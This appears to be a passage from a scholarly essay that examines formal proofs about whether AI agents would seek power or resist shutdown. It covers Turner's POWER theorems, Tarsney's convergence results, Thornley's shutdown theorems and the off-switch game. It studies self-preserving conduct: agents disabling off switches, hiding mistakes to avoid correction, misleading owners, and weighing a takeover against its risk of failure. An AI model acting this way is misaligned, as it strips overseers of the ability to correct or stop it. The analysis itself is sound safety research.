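A simpler case has no rooms. An agent chooses among four end states, one of which is shutdown, and receives that state's reward forever. The rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and there are 24 ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of those, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other 18, or 3/4 of them. The stranger reached the same fraction for Ana's lunch, where the stall played the role of shutdown.

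The figure depends on how finely the modeller divides things up, as it did with the outcomes that differed only by a pebble. If the agent can pick any end state and there are no ties, the count is as follows.

| How the modeller draws the end states | How often shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One shutdown state, three others | 25% |
| One shutdown state, one state for "still running" | 50% |
| Three shutdown states, three others | 50% |
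| One shutdown state, 99 others | 1% |

The machine and its surroundings can be the same in every row. The odds are even if we lump all the ways of running into one state. They are also even if we distinguish being switched off in the laboratory from being switched off in a warehouse or a museum, as long as the machine can choose among these.

Adding a harmless record to the description of each state can change how many end states we count. Suppose the agent first stops or carries on, and then picks one of three acts. The acts lead to three different end states if it carried on, but have no effect if it stopped. That gives one shutdown state and three others, so shutdown is best 25% of the time. If the description of each state also includes a log of the acts the agent picked, there are three shutdown states and three others, and shutdown is best half the time. Adding the log turns Gallow's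 small worlds into grand ones. The 25% figure still holds for agents that ignore the log, but we can't tell from the map alone which differences an agent will ignore.

### What the map already contains

Each drawing above has a shutdown state with no way out. A machine that people switch off at night and restart in the morning isn't in such a state. Turner and colleagues show that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in one step, the states' POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. So a patient agent that could count on a prompt restart would lose almost no POWER by being off. The agent loses options through shutdown only to the extent that shutdown is permanent, or that it can't rely on anyone to turn it back on.

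The agent can also reach the other end states by choosing them. In the example with two rooms, shutdown is one of the agent's own acts, so the count favours the agent not switching itself off. In the paper's Pac-Man example, which is closer to a threat, going left from the player's position means meeting a ghost and dying, while other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run patterns of play. A perfectly patient player tends not to go left, even though most of the reward functions in the count have nothing to do with the game's score. But the ghosts are part of the fixed rules of the environment. Whether they chase the player doesn't depend on what it does, and the player only has to go another way to avoid them.

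To represent a person ready to press the shutdown switch, a modeller needs a different map, in which doing nothing leads to the shutdown state and disabling the switch leads to the other three states. The count is again 18 out of 24 in favour of disabling the switch. But the modeller has now assumed that the person will press the switch, which is the threat premise, and that disabling it works, which is half of the cost premise.

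The choice of map matters even more if resistance can fail. Suppose a failed attempt leaves the agent in the same shutdown state as complying would have. The agent then loses nothing by trying, so resisting is better in 18 of the 24 permutations (75%), even if it works only one time in a thousand. Suppose instead that people store a machine that complies and scrap one that resists, so that failure leads to a separate, fifth end state. This is the same set-up as the earlier toy case with bell-curve draws, where a 10% chance of success gave a 52.5% chance of resisting. The forecast is lower because the modeller drew two shutdown states instead of one.

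The other half of the cost premise depends on the agent's patience. The proof about shutdown uses average reward over an endless future, which no one-off sacrifice affects. The agent could spend a thousand years disabling its switch without lowering its average. For an agent with a deadline, like the machine whose goal was to fetch milk as soon as possible, the delay itself would be the loss. A permanent reduction in reward does affect the average. In the case with rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, if staying on requires a guard duty that takes 1.5 off every later reward, the agent avoids shutdown in 12 of the 24 permutations. If the reduction is 2.5, it does so in only six.

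### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on this dependence on the map. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large closed network of states that stand for harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. It also has its own door, so by the theorem about acts, most permutations favour going in at every discount rate. A perfectly patient agent that could settle in any of 97 places in Dreamland or three outside would choose Dreamland 97% of the time.

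Thorstad considers two replies. Turner and colleagues could accept the result and say that most agents would go to Dreamland. Designers could then deal with the danger by teaching machines about Dreamland, so the theorem would have identified a threat with an easy fix. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has "considerable sympathy" for this reply, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If an agent would treat a thousand ways of counting sheep much like one shutdown state, then shutdown being only one state on the map tells us little about whether the agent would avoid it. In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad adds that the discussion would then have to turn to how agents evaluate states, where most of the theorems no longer help.

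Hardly anyone would rely on the first reply in practice. An engineer would be plainly wrong to expect a dangerous machine to move into a sheep-counting annexe built next to it just because the annexe had more rooms. The second reply seems right, and it can save some of the original conclusion. A machine built to do something in the outside world probably cares about differences between its running states, such as how much of the job gets done, and cares little about differences between ways of being idle. Running therefore offers such a machine more variety of the kind it cares about. But this is a claim about the machine's desires, and a designer who wanted a machine to be content with being off would try to make it false.

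### Where the proof stops

In the discussion at the end of the paper, Turner and colleagues go beyond their theorems, and they mostly say so. They imagine designers who hope to deactivate a misbehaving agent, and write that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent this "if physically possible". The claim depends heavily on that condition. Whether a machine can stop people from deactivating it depends on locks, power supplies, copies, and what people do when they notice, and the model of the environment includes these only if someone adds them.

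Turner and colleagues then conjecture, without proof, that very patient agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents. The conjecture has some intuitive support, since a resource often lets its owner reach more end states. But proving it would require a model with at least one other agent, whose options shrink as the first agent's grow, and the theorems have only one agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

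An agent can gain POWER without making anyone else worse off. The same paper suggests that a robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. This also benefits the vase's owner. Thorstad argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown helps to answer the objection that people could simply switch off a machine that had set out to disempower them, but doesn't explain why the machine would set out to do so. It would explain that if the machine had to disempower people in order to stay on, but this is a further claim about the situation, which the theorems don't prove.

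The optimal action also doesn't always lead to the state with more POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a small environment where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal two-thirds of the time, because going through the higher-POWER state is a detour for most reward functions. So even within the model, the claim that agents tend to seek power is true only for certain layouts.

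Turner and colleagues also acknowledged that their results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and real tasks rarely allow complete observation. Irregular chance events can also break the exact match between regions that the proofs need. The researchers still expected the main conclusions to hold beyond these conditions, but stated that they had not proved that superintelligent machines would seek power.

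Turner has since become more critical of the paper than most of its readers. He has called optimal policies a misleading way to think about how trained machines behave, and has said that the paper confused the reward that shapes a system during training with the goals the system ends up with. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan with goals of their own. In March 2024 he published *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, in which he says he sees no good evidence or argument that future language models will pose an existential risk without someone prompting them towards a large-scale task. His remaining worries in that essay are mostly about what people do with AI: turning models into agents and giving them huge projects, automating economic decisions under competitive pressure, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power and wealth in opaque automated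 systems and their owners.

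## Proofs that rank positions by power: survival, risk and near-total control

Turner and colleagues measured how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over reward functions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* instead compares positions by what an agent could bring about from each. In it, Tarsney shows that under certain conditions every agent with any preferences at all picks the more powerful of two positions, which is a much stronger result than a tendency to do so. He thinks survival, compared with death, typically meets those conditions if we idealise slightly and assume that a living agent could get the result of its own death by doing nothing. Whether the result applies to survival depends heavily on that assumption.

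### What an agent can bring about

Tarsney works with finite decision trees like Ana's. His version of a desire function is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. A plan for every fork the agent might reach gives each outcome a definite probability, and the full list of these probabilities is a lottery. The agent can also choose between plans at random, so it can get any mixture of the lotteries available to it.

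With three outcomes, A, B and C, every lottery is a point in a triangle. Each corner makes one outcome certain, the centre gives all three equal odds, and a point on an edge gives one outcome no chance. The lotteries the agent can bring about from a position form a region of the triangle, which has no dents or holes because the agent can mix them. If the agent can't influence what happens, the region is a single point.

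Tarsney puts three conditions on a random utility function. It must be symmetric, the requirement about reassigning numbers that he uses in place of independence. It must be regular, meaning that every range of utility functions, however narrow, has a probability above zero. And the probability that the agent values every outcome equally must be zero, because such a system would have no final goals and would hardly count as an agent. If two positions are worth the same to the agent, it picks between them at random.

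A ranking of positions by power is weakly convergent if a random agent, choosing between any two positions that the ranking compares, is at least as likely to pick the higher one as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to pick the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent picks the higher one with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

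### Four ways of having more power

The simplest power relation is inclusion, where one position has more power than another if the agent can bring about everything it could from the other, and more. Suppose the first position lets the agent choose between A and B, and the second lets it choose among A, B and C. Ignoring ties between outcomes, a third of random agents like C best, so they choose the second position. The rest can get their favourite outcome from either position, so they toss a coin. In total, 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3 of random agents choose the second position.

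The general proof works the same way. If the larger region contains a lottery outside the smaller one, and the smaller one has no dents, we can draw a straight line that separates the two. That line corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in the smaller region. Slightly different utility functions do so too, and by regularity their combined probability is above zero. No utility function favours the smaller region, since the larger one contains all of it. Inclusion is therefore strictly convergent, but it isn't absolutely convergent, because some agents have no use for the extra lotteries.

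Interiority is a stronger condition, which requires everything in the smaller region to lie strictly inside the larger one, with room to move in every direction. Suppose that in one position the three outcomes are equally likely and the agent can't change that, while in the other it can raise any one of them to 40%, leaving 30% for each of the others. In the second position, the agent can make its favourite outcome a little more likely, so that position is better for every agent that isn't indifferent among all three. This result is called absolute convergence. But the improvement is only a tenth of the gap between the agent's favourite outcome and the average of the three, so an agent can be certain to prefer more power even when it gains almost nothing from it.

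These two relations compare only positions whose outcomes overlap. Permuted inclusion covers more cases by letting us rename outcomes first, much as Turner and colleagues looked for a copy of one set of options inside another. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a region or its renamed copy, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it worse. The agent therefore has at least even odds of preferring the position with more power, but Tarsney shows that the odds may be no better than even. In his example, going up gives outcomes A, B and C the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down gives more power, because swapping the names of A and B turns the lottery from going up into one of the two from going down. But an agent that prefers A to B goes up and an agent that prefers B to A goes down, so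 the extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

Combining renaming with interiority restores a real tilt. Suppose that in one position A has a 60% chance and B and C have 20% each, whatever the agent does. In the other, B starts at 60% and A and C at 20% each, but the agent can move ten percentage points from any outcome to any other. If the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, it picks the second position 7/12 of the time, or about 58% (a new calculation). The excess over one half comes from agents that prefer A to B so slightly that the adjustment is worth more to them than the first position's higher chance of A.

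| Power relation | What the stronger position offers | Highest standard it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one does, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | The same, with room to move in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion after renaming outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority after renaming outcomes | Strict |

### Survival and the option of doing nothing

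A dead agent makes no more choices, so death leaves it with a single lottery, whatever the world does without it. Tarsney supposes, "with a modicum of idealization", that a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. If so, survival gives more power than death by inclusion. Unless that lottery falls exactly on the boundary of the set the survivor can choose from, survival also gives more power by interiority, and every agent with any preferences chooses to live. In the cases that Gallow and Turner et al. describe, by contrast, some agents with random desires are better off dead.

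Whether this is a modest idealisation depends on which outcomes count as the same. Suppose death always leads to A, while a survivor can choose among A, B and C, and gets A by staying idle. If A is the same outcome whether the agent is dead or idle, a random agent picks survival 5/6 of the time. The remaining sixth are agents that like A best and chose death by a coin toss, and none of them would give up anything to die. But if "A with the agent dead" and "A with the agent sitting idle" are separate outcomes, there are four outcomes in all, and a quarter of random agents prefer the one that requires death.

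The result about interiority is even more fragile, because death's lottery can lie strictly inside the survivor's region only if every outcome on the list has some chance of happening after the agent dies. If the list includes "the agent is still running next year", that outcome has no chance after death, so death's lottery lies on the edge of the triangle, where no region can surround it. Tarsney allows for boundary cases of this kind but treats them as exceptions. They are the norm whenever an outcome specifies whether the agent survived, as outcomes in a forecast about shutdown often would.

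Other people also react differently to a machine that is off and one that is on but idle. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists cases in which a system has no use for continued operation, such as when its task is finished or another system is taking over. Suppose a hospital will replace its faulty scheduling program only after shutting it down. If the program's goal is for patients to get their appointments, being shut down serves that goal better than staying on and idle. We could repair the idealisation by letting the surviving system switch itself off later, so that survival includes shutdown after a short delay. This works if the delay is harmless and the system can still switch itself off, though a system that survives only to switch itself off isn't much of a threat.

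The same problem arises for an agent that cares what people want. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, since the agent may also want to respect human preferences. Tarsney's proof avoids this objection because its utility function already covers all of the agent's goals, but the objection still applies to the idealisation that doing nothing is a full substitute for death. If people have asked the agent to shut down, sitting idle is a refusal, so an agent that wants people to get what they asked for can't achieve that by sitting idle. The idealisation therefore holds only if the agent doesn't care about the request, which is a version of the indifference premise.

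*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a formal counterexample. It treats death as a state with zero reward and proves that certain idealised learning agents avoid death if their rewards while alive are positive and seek it if those rewards are negative. An agent that loses a point for every step it is alive, even when idle, can get a reward of zero only by dying. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards an agent gets while alive can make it seek death instead of avoiding it, without changing how it ranks the lives in which it never dies.

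Tarsney reasons similarly about information. An agent can ignore whatever it learns, so free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to it. He relates this to Good's theorem that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that maximises expected utility. He finds the link to money, energy and computing power weaker, because these would have to help with every possible end.

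Even where survival is the better position, the proof leaves out what the agent must do to survive, so it still does not show that the agent would resist people.

### How much risk is power worth?

Gallow complains that some definitions make the value of power a tautology. That complaint could apply to inclusion and interiority, and Tarsney concedes that his first two results are elementary. He replies that they also bear on what an agent will give up for power. If one position has more power than another by interiority, any agent with preferences will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. If it has more power only by inclusion, an agent may accept some risk to reach it, but will never accept any to reach the weaker position.

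Let *L* be the value of the less powerful position, *H* the value of the more powerful one, *F* the value of failure, and *q* the chance of failing. The gamble is worth taking when (1 − *q*)*H* + *qF* > *L*, which rearranges to

*q* < (*H* − *L*)/(*H* − *F*).

Suppose an agent values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0. If the three are equally likely and it has no influence, its position is worth 0.5. If it could raise the chance of A to 40%, leaving 30% each for B and C, its position would be worth 0.55. If a failed attempt to gain this influence leads to C, the agent should try if the chance of failing is below 1/11, or about 9%. If success would instead give it complete control, worth 1, it should try as long as the chance of failing is below 50%.

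How many random agents would take such a gamble depends on the distribution their utilities are drawn from. For the new figures below, each of three outcomes gets a utility drawn independently between 0 and 1, a distribution that Tarsney mentions. The figures are also based on the assumption that failure always brings the outcome the agent likes least.

| Chance of failing | Agents that try for slight influence (one outcome raised to 40%) | Agents that try for complete control |
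|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 100% |
| 10% | 42% | 100% |
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 80% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

All these agents prefer slight influence to none, but fewer than half would accept a one-in-ten chance of their worst outcome to get it. In the earlier toy case of resistance, failure led to a random outcome, and the probability of resisting never fell below one half. Here it falls to zero, because failure reliably leads to an outcome that is bad for the agent. People can rely on this deterrent only if they know what the agent would dislike, and an observer who treats its desires as random doesn't know that.

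Other distributions give very different numbers. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely outcomes and the prize is again complete control. If each outcome's value is drawn independently between 0 and 1, nearly all agents would accept a 40% chance of failing and hardly any would accept 60%. An agent that values ninety-nine of the outcomes at 1 and the other at 0 would accept only a risk below 1%, since it can already expect 0.99. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 would accept any risk below 99%. We could fill a population almost entirely with either kind of agent, include a small share of every other kind, and still satisfy Tarsney's three conditions.

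### Positions that no ranking can order

Tarsney admits that inclusion and interiority seldom apply to real choices, because almost any act closes off something that another would have left open. A better-paid job, for example, may take up the evenings. He argues that the results are still useful as approximations, just as economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games even though no real game goes on forever. He also proves that no ranking of every pair of positions can meet the weak standard while also meeting the strict standard for the pairs it doesn't rank as equal.

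Tarsney's proof extends the earlier case of easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents to any number of outcomes. With ten outcomes, an agent that wants only one has a 1/9 chance of getting it if it can rule out another, but a 1/4 chance if it can instead raise the probability of the one it wants. An agent happy with nine of the ten does better by ruling out the tenth. Tarsney's conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either kind of agent, so ranking either position above the other is wrong for one of these populations.

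A numerical score has the same problem. Tarsney considers scoring a position by how likely the agent could make each event, where an event is any set of outcomes, and averaging over all events. In the three-outcome version, ruling one out scores about 0.69, and raising one to 3/5 scores 0.65. (The scores are new calculations.) Using the higher score to predict what a hard-to-please population would choose gives the wrong answer. Easy-to-please agents want protection against the few outcomes they dislike, while hard-to-please agents want a better chance at the few they like. An agent whose utilities cluster near 0 and 1 in equal numbers mostly wants to land in the upper half and cares little about the very best or worst outcomes. These are different kinds of power, and we need to know something about an agent's desires to predict which kind it will seek.

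### When nearly everything is within reach

Trade-offs disappear for an agent with absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent has every lottery available to it, so no other position can offer it more. No agent prefers another position to absolute power, and an agent is indifferent between the two only if the other position already lets it guarantee an outcome it likes best. Expected utility also changes smoothly with the set of available lotteries, so an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be in nearly as good a position.

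Tarsney concludes that his results predict more about agents that have "a good shot" at near-absolute power than about agents in a crowded world. Today even the most powerful people can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking power carries great risks and usually means giving up a quiet private life. He thinks the convergence results may predict relatively little about machines in a world like that. If a machine could plausibly gain near-total control, he expects most agents would be tempted to try, unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a great deal by trying.

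Those exceptions can be large. An agent that expects 0.95 if it leaves people in charge, and 0 if it tries to take over and fails, should refuse any attempt with more than a 5% chance of failure, even if success would bring absolute power. People can therefore reduce the temptation by making cooperation more rewarding as well as by making takeover harder. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would have "a good shot", which is a claim about people's defences and the larger part of the cost premise.

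An agent may also care about how it gets power. Tarsney grants that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would rule out absolute convergence. He thinks the weaker forms might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires has no reason to think it more likely to dislike seeking power than to enjoy it. That seems right, but if such feelings are strong compared with everything else the agent wants, they move the probability that it seeks power closer to 50%. Tarsney says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. That worry applies if the goals of real systems are anything like random, which he says explicitly he hasn't argued for.

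### Power to do things and power over people

All of Tarsney's relations describe an agent's power to bring things about. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes this from power over people, which is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. When one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other loses power by definition. But an agent can gain power to do things without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, and patients gain years in which to do what they want. So we can't infer that people will lose power because a machine will seek it, unless we switch from one meaning of "power" to the other. Tarsney notes that his kind of power needn't be rivalrous, giving the example of friends so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings on a shared pizza.

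Bales also distinguishes three possible meanings of "disempowerment". People suffer domination if AI systems have illegitimate power over them, incapacitation if they lose the ability to build decent lives, and disenfranchisement if humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. These can occur separately. For example, if machines ran the rest of the galaxy and left the Earth to us, humanity could flourish here and still be largely disenfranchised. The shutdown debate concerns a lasting inability to steer what happens, which is closest to disenfranchisement. Thorstad observes that POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, matches none of the three, and that an agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity. The same is true of a large set of lotteries.

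Bales describes two routes from one kind of power to the other. A machine might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from threatening it. This requires its abilities to fall in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where it is strong enough to control people but still has something to gain from their work or fear from their opposition. Such a zone may not exist. The route is also most direct if force works better than trade. That is far from certain, because people could retaliate with the AI systems they still control or ally with a rival machine.

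A machine might instead take resources that people need without aiming to control those people. This doesn't require a Goldilocks zone, but the machine must have a use for very large amounts of resources. A program whose goal is to give good advice on one stock trade in the next minute has little use for most of the world's resources, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, might always have a use for more. Bales calls the second kind of goal broadly scoped, and regards whether AI systems will have such goals as an open empirical question. Assuming a random utility function over final outcomes doesn't settle the question, because Tarsney's conditions don't specify how much of the world an outcome describes.

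Near-absolute power affects the two routes differently. A machine that already had it would have little to fear from people and little use for their labour, so the usual motives for controlling them would weaken, though it might still see them as an obstacle while it was gaining that power. But it might dominate people even if it left them alone, because on one view that Bales discusses, domination requires only the ability to control people illegitimately. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, machines become vastly more capable than people and pursue broadly scoped goals without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

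## Proofs about an agent with an off switch: which preferences lead to resistance

An agent can be hard to switch off if it simply prefers running on to shutting down and has some way of acting on that preference, even if it has no insatiable appetite for power. Another group of proofs starts from this point and includes the off switch in the model. Most of them are about which preferences would lead the agent to interfere with the switch, and they don't draw its desires at random.

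Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set the problem that most of this work tries to solve in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to correct it, and they treat shutdown as the crudest kind of correction. They want a utility function that makes the agent do its normal job until someone presses a button, then shut down. The function should also give the agent no reason to prevent or cause the press, and should make any agents it builds obey the button too.

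Thornley (2024) states the problem more briefly in *The shutdown problem*. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, shouldn't try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be easy, since a machine that does nothing doesn't resist shutdown. The problem also doesn't arise for a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which presumably doesn't know that people could switch it off and couldn't stop them if it did.

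### Paying the agent to shut down

One obvious approach is to give the agent two goals and a button that switches it from one to the other. Until someone presses the button, the agent pursues its ordinary goal. After that, it gets a fixed utility *S* for shutting down and less for anything else. This agent always shuts down when someone presses the button, but it can also predict that a press would change its goal. Soares and colleagues prove that when *S* is too low, the agent will make a press less likely if it can, even if doing so has some downside. When *S* is too high, it will make a press more likely if it can.

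Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that the agent expects 10 from its ordinary goal and thinks there is a 50% chance that the button will be pressed. It can lower that chance to 10% by hiding its mistakes or raise it to 90% by behaving alarmingly, and either action lowers its utility by 1. By the inequality (*p* − *r*)(*V* − *S*) > *c*, hiding its mistakes is worthwhile when 0.4 × (10 − *S*) > 1, which means that *S*, the value it expects if the button is pressed, is below 7.5. Behaving alarmingly is worthwhile when *S* is above 12.5. Between those values, the agent does neither.

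That safe range exists because tampering carries a penalty. Without the penalty, only *S* = 10 would work. Soares and colleagues suggest setting the payoff equal to the most the agent could get from its ordinary goal, which works in their simple model. Stuart Armstrong, one of those colleagues, has proposed a correction that varies to keep the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. Thornley thinks the idea shows some promise, but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents could still fail to be safe to shut down. Indifference is also weak protection, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to repair it if it breaks.

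### Any preference is enough

Thornley's first theorem does without payoffs. The agent can *leave* the button alone, *prevent* the press (or at least try to), or try to *cause* it. Preventing makes a press less likely than leaving does, and causing makes it more likely. The choice affects nothing else. The theorem has six assumptions, which in plain words are:

1. The agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
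2. It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each act by what it predicts would follow.
3. It doesn't mind tampering as such, so two futures that differ only in whether it tampered are equally good to it.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
5. If it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
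6. It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.

Given these, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button press if it prefers the future in which nobody presses the button, and to cause the press if it prefers the future in which someone does. The main idea of the proof is that an agent that doesn't mind tampering treats all three acts as gambles between the same two futures, so it picks the act that gives the best chance of the future it prefers.

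The strength of the preference doesn't matter, and neither does how well tampering works. An agent with almost nothing to gain from continuing to run will still tamper, even if tampering only lowers the chance that the switch is pressed from 50% to 49.9%.

The theorem assumes much of what one would have to show to predict resistance. The agent believes that people might press the button, which is the threat premise. It can make the press less likely at no cost, which is most of the cost premise. This third assumption also covers a small part of the indifference premise, since an agent that cared about people's wishes might well mind tampering with their button. Given these assumptions, though, the agent needs only some preference between the two futures to resist, not a love of power or any particular goal.

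Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent would have difficulty avoiding such a preference. It assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that whenever the agent has no preference between two futures, it regards them as exactly equal in value. Thornley imagines an agent that finds facts for people and might find anywhere from zero to five before either an early or a late shutdown. To be of much use, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the shutdown comes at the same time. If it is indifferent between three facts with an early shutdown and four with a late one, it must therefore prefer five with a late shutdown to three with an early one. So each early future can be exactly as good as at most one late future. Of the 36 pairs of an early and a late future, the agent can be indifferent about at most six, and in the other 30 or more it has a preference that could lead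 it to tamper.

An agent may prefer to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building such agents. Soares and colleagues worry that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get people to shut it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome this problem. The agent could cause minor or serious harm, but it would have little reason to seek lasting control over people.

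Tampering usually requires giving something up. Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent that will give up something now for more later will, in some cases, also make sacrifices now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. The more patient the agent, the larger the sacrifice it will make. In Thornley's example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 facts to avoid a shutdown and find the 101. The example assumes that shutdown is certain without the sacrifice and that the sacrifice is certain to prevent it. If resistance can fail and leave the agent with no facts, an agent that simply counts facts should make the sacrifice only if resistance works more than 50/101 of the time, or about half (a new calculation). People can therefore discourage even a patient agent from resisting by making resistance unreliable enough.

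Designers could also try to break the third assumption by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this could give people real assurance. An agent trained not to block access to the button might still make a decoy button, mislead its owners, or get another agent to interfere. And an aversion strong enough to prevent tampering in every training situation may not outweigh a much bigger opportunity later. Soares and colleagues compare adding penalties for resistance to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. These are good reasons not to rely on such training alone, but they don't show that the aversion would usually fail.

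### The off-switch game

In the models so far, pressing the off switch gives the agent no information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a reason to care why the person pressed it. The robot in this model wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. This is the kind of model behind Russell's claim that a robot unsure of its objective won't disable its switch to fetch the coffee.

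Suppose the act is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. A person who always knew which case she was in would allow the good act and stop the bad one, so waiting would be worth 6. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

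The robot should therefore defer to her if *e* is below 0.4, which is also how often it would be wrong if it acted at once. Whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot thinks the act is probably good, it should defer only to someone who makes fewer mistakes than it would.

| How sure the robot is that the act is good | It defers if the person errs less than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 40% of the time |
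| 90% | 10% of the time |
| 99% | 1% of the time |

A robot that is certain can never gain by waiting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

High stakes make deference easier to justify. If the act is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −500 with probability 0.01, acting at once is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 14.9*e*. The robot should then defer to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time, even though it is 99% sure. But it has to know how bad the rare outcome would be. (These figures and those in the table are new calculations.)

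Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. If the robot instead treats the person like lightning, which strikes regardless of what the act is worth, waiting is never better than the best of its other two options. When the robot's belief about the act's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring is

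σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′ is how quickly the person's chance of allowing an act rises with the act's value, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the act's value. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

Sometimes an agent ought to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't stop just because the toddler presses a big red button. They also warn that if designers try to make a robot safer by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, it will do its job worse, especially if it has many actions to choose from. In their model, the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were another, the robot might disable the switch, consult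 that source, and then decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's "internal satisfaction" and assume that they can complain if it goes wrong. The agent may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and eager to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people, because it is uncertain about how to maximise satisfaction and not about whether that is what people want. In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is always about what the person wants, and designers have to build an agent with that kind of uncertainty before the theorem applies.

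Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, assumes the robot has the right aim and still finds two ways deference can fail. The first is that the robot may not want to learn. Good's theorem on the value of free information assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case, or that lack precise probabilities, sometimes do better by their own standards if they avoid free information. So do some agents that aren't sure they will update correctly, and Neth argues that advanced machines should have such doubts, because exact updating is computationally very hard and any physical system can malfunction. Deference is therefore not guaranteed, but this doesn't show that such agents would refuse to learn in most situations.

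Neth's second objection is that the robot may misread the person. In one of his examples, an assistant called Rob can book a hotel for Alice, and Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 and asking her first is worth 40.5, so asking gains him little. If Rob mishears Alice's "yes" or "no" as its opposite with probability *m*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*m*. By this new calculation, a 1.2% chance of mishearing is about enough for him to book without asking.

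If Rob's beliefs are well founded, Alice loses nothing on average when he books without asking. The danger is that an equally confident assistant with wrong beliefs would also see no point in asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that the robot may have reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. For example, a person who can't see that the road ahead is flooded might sensibly stop a delivery robot when it leaves its route.

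### When people ask the agent to stop

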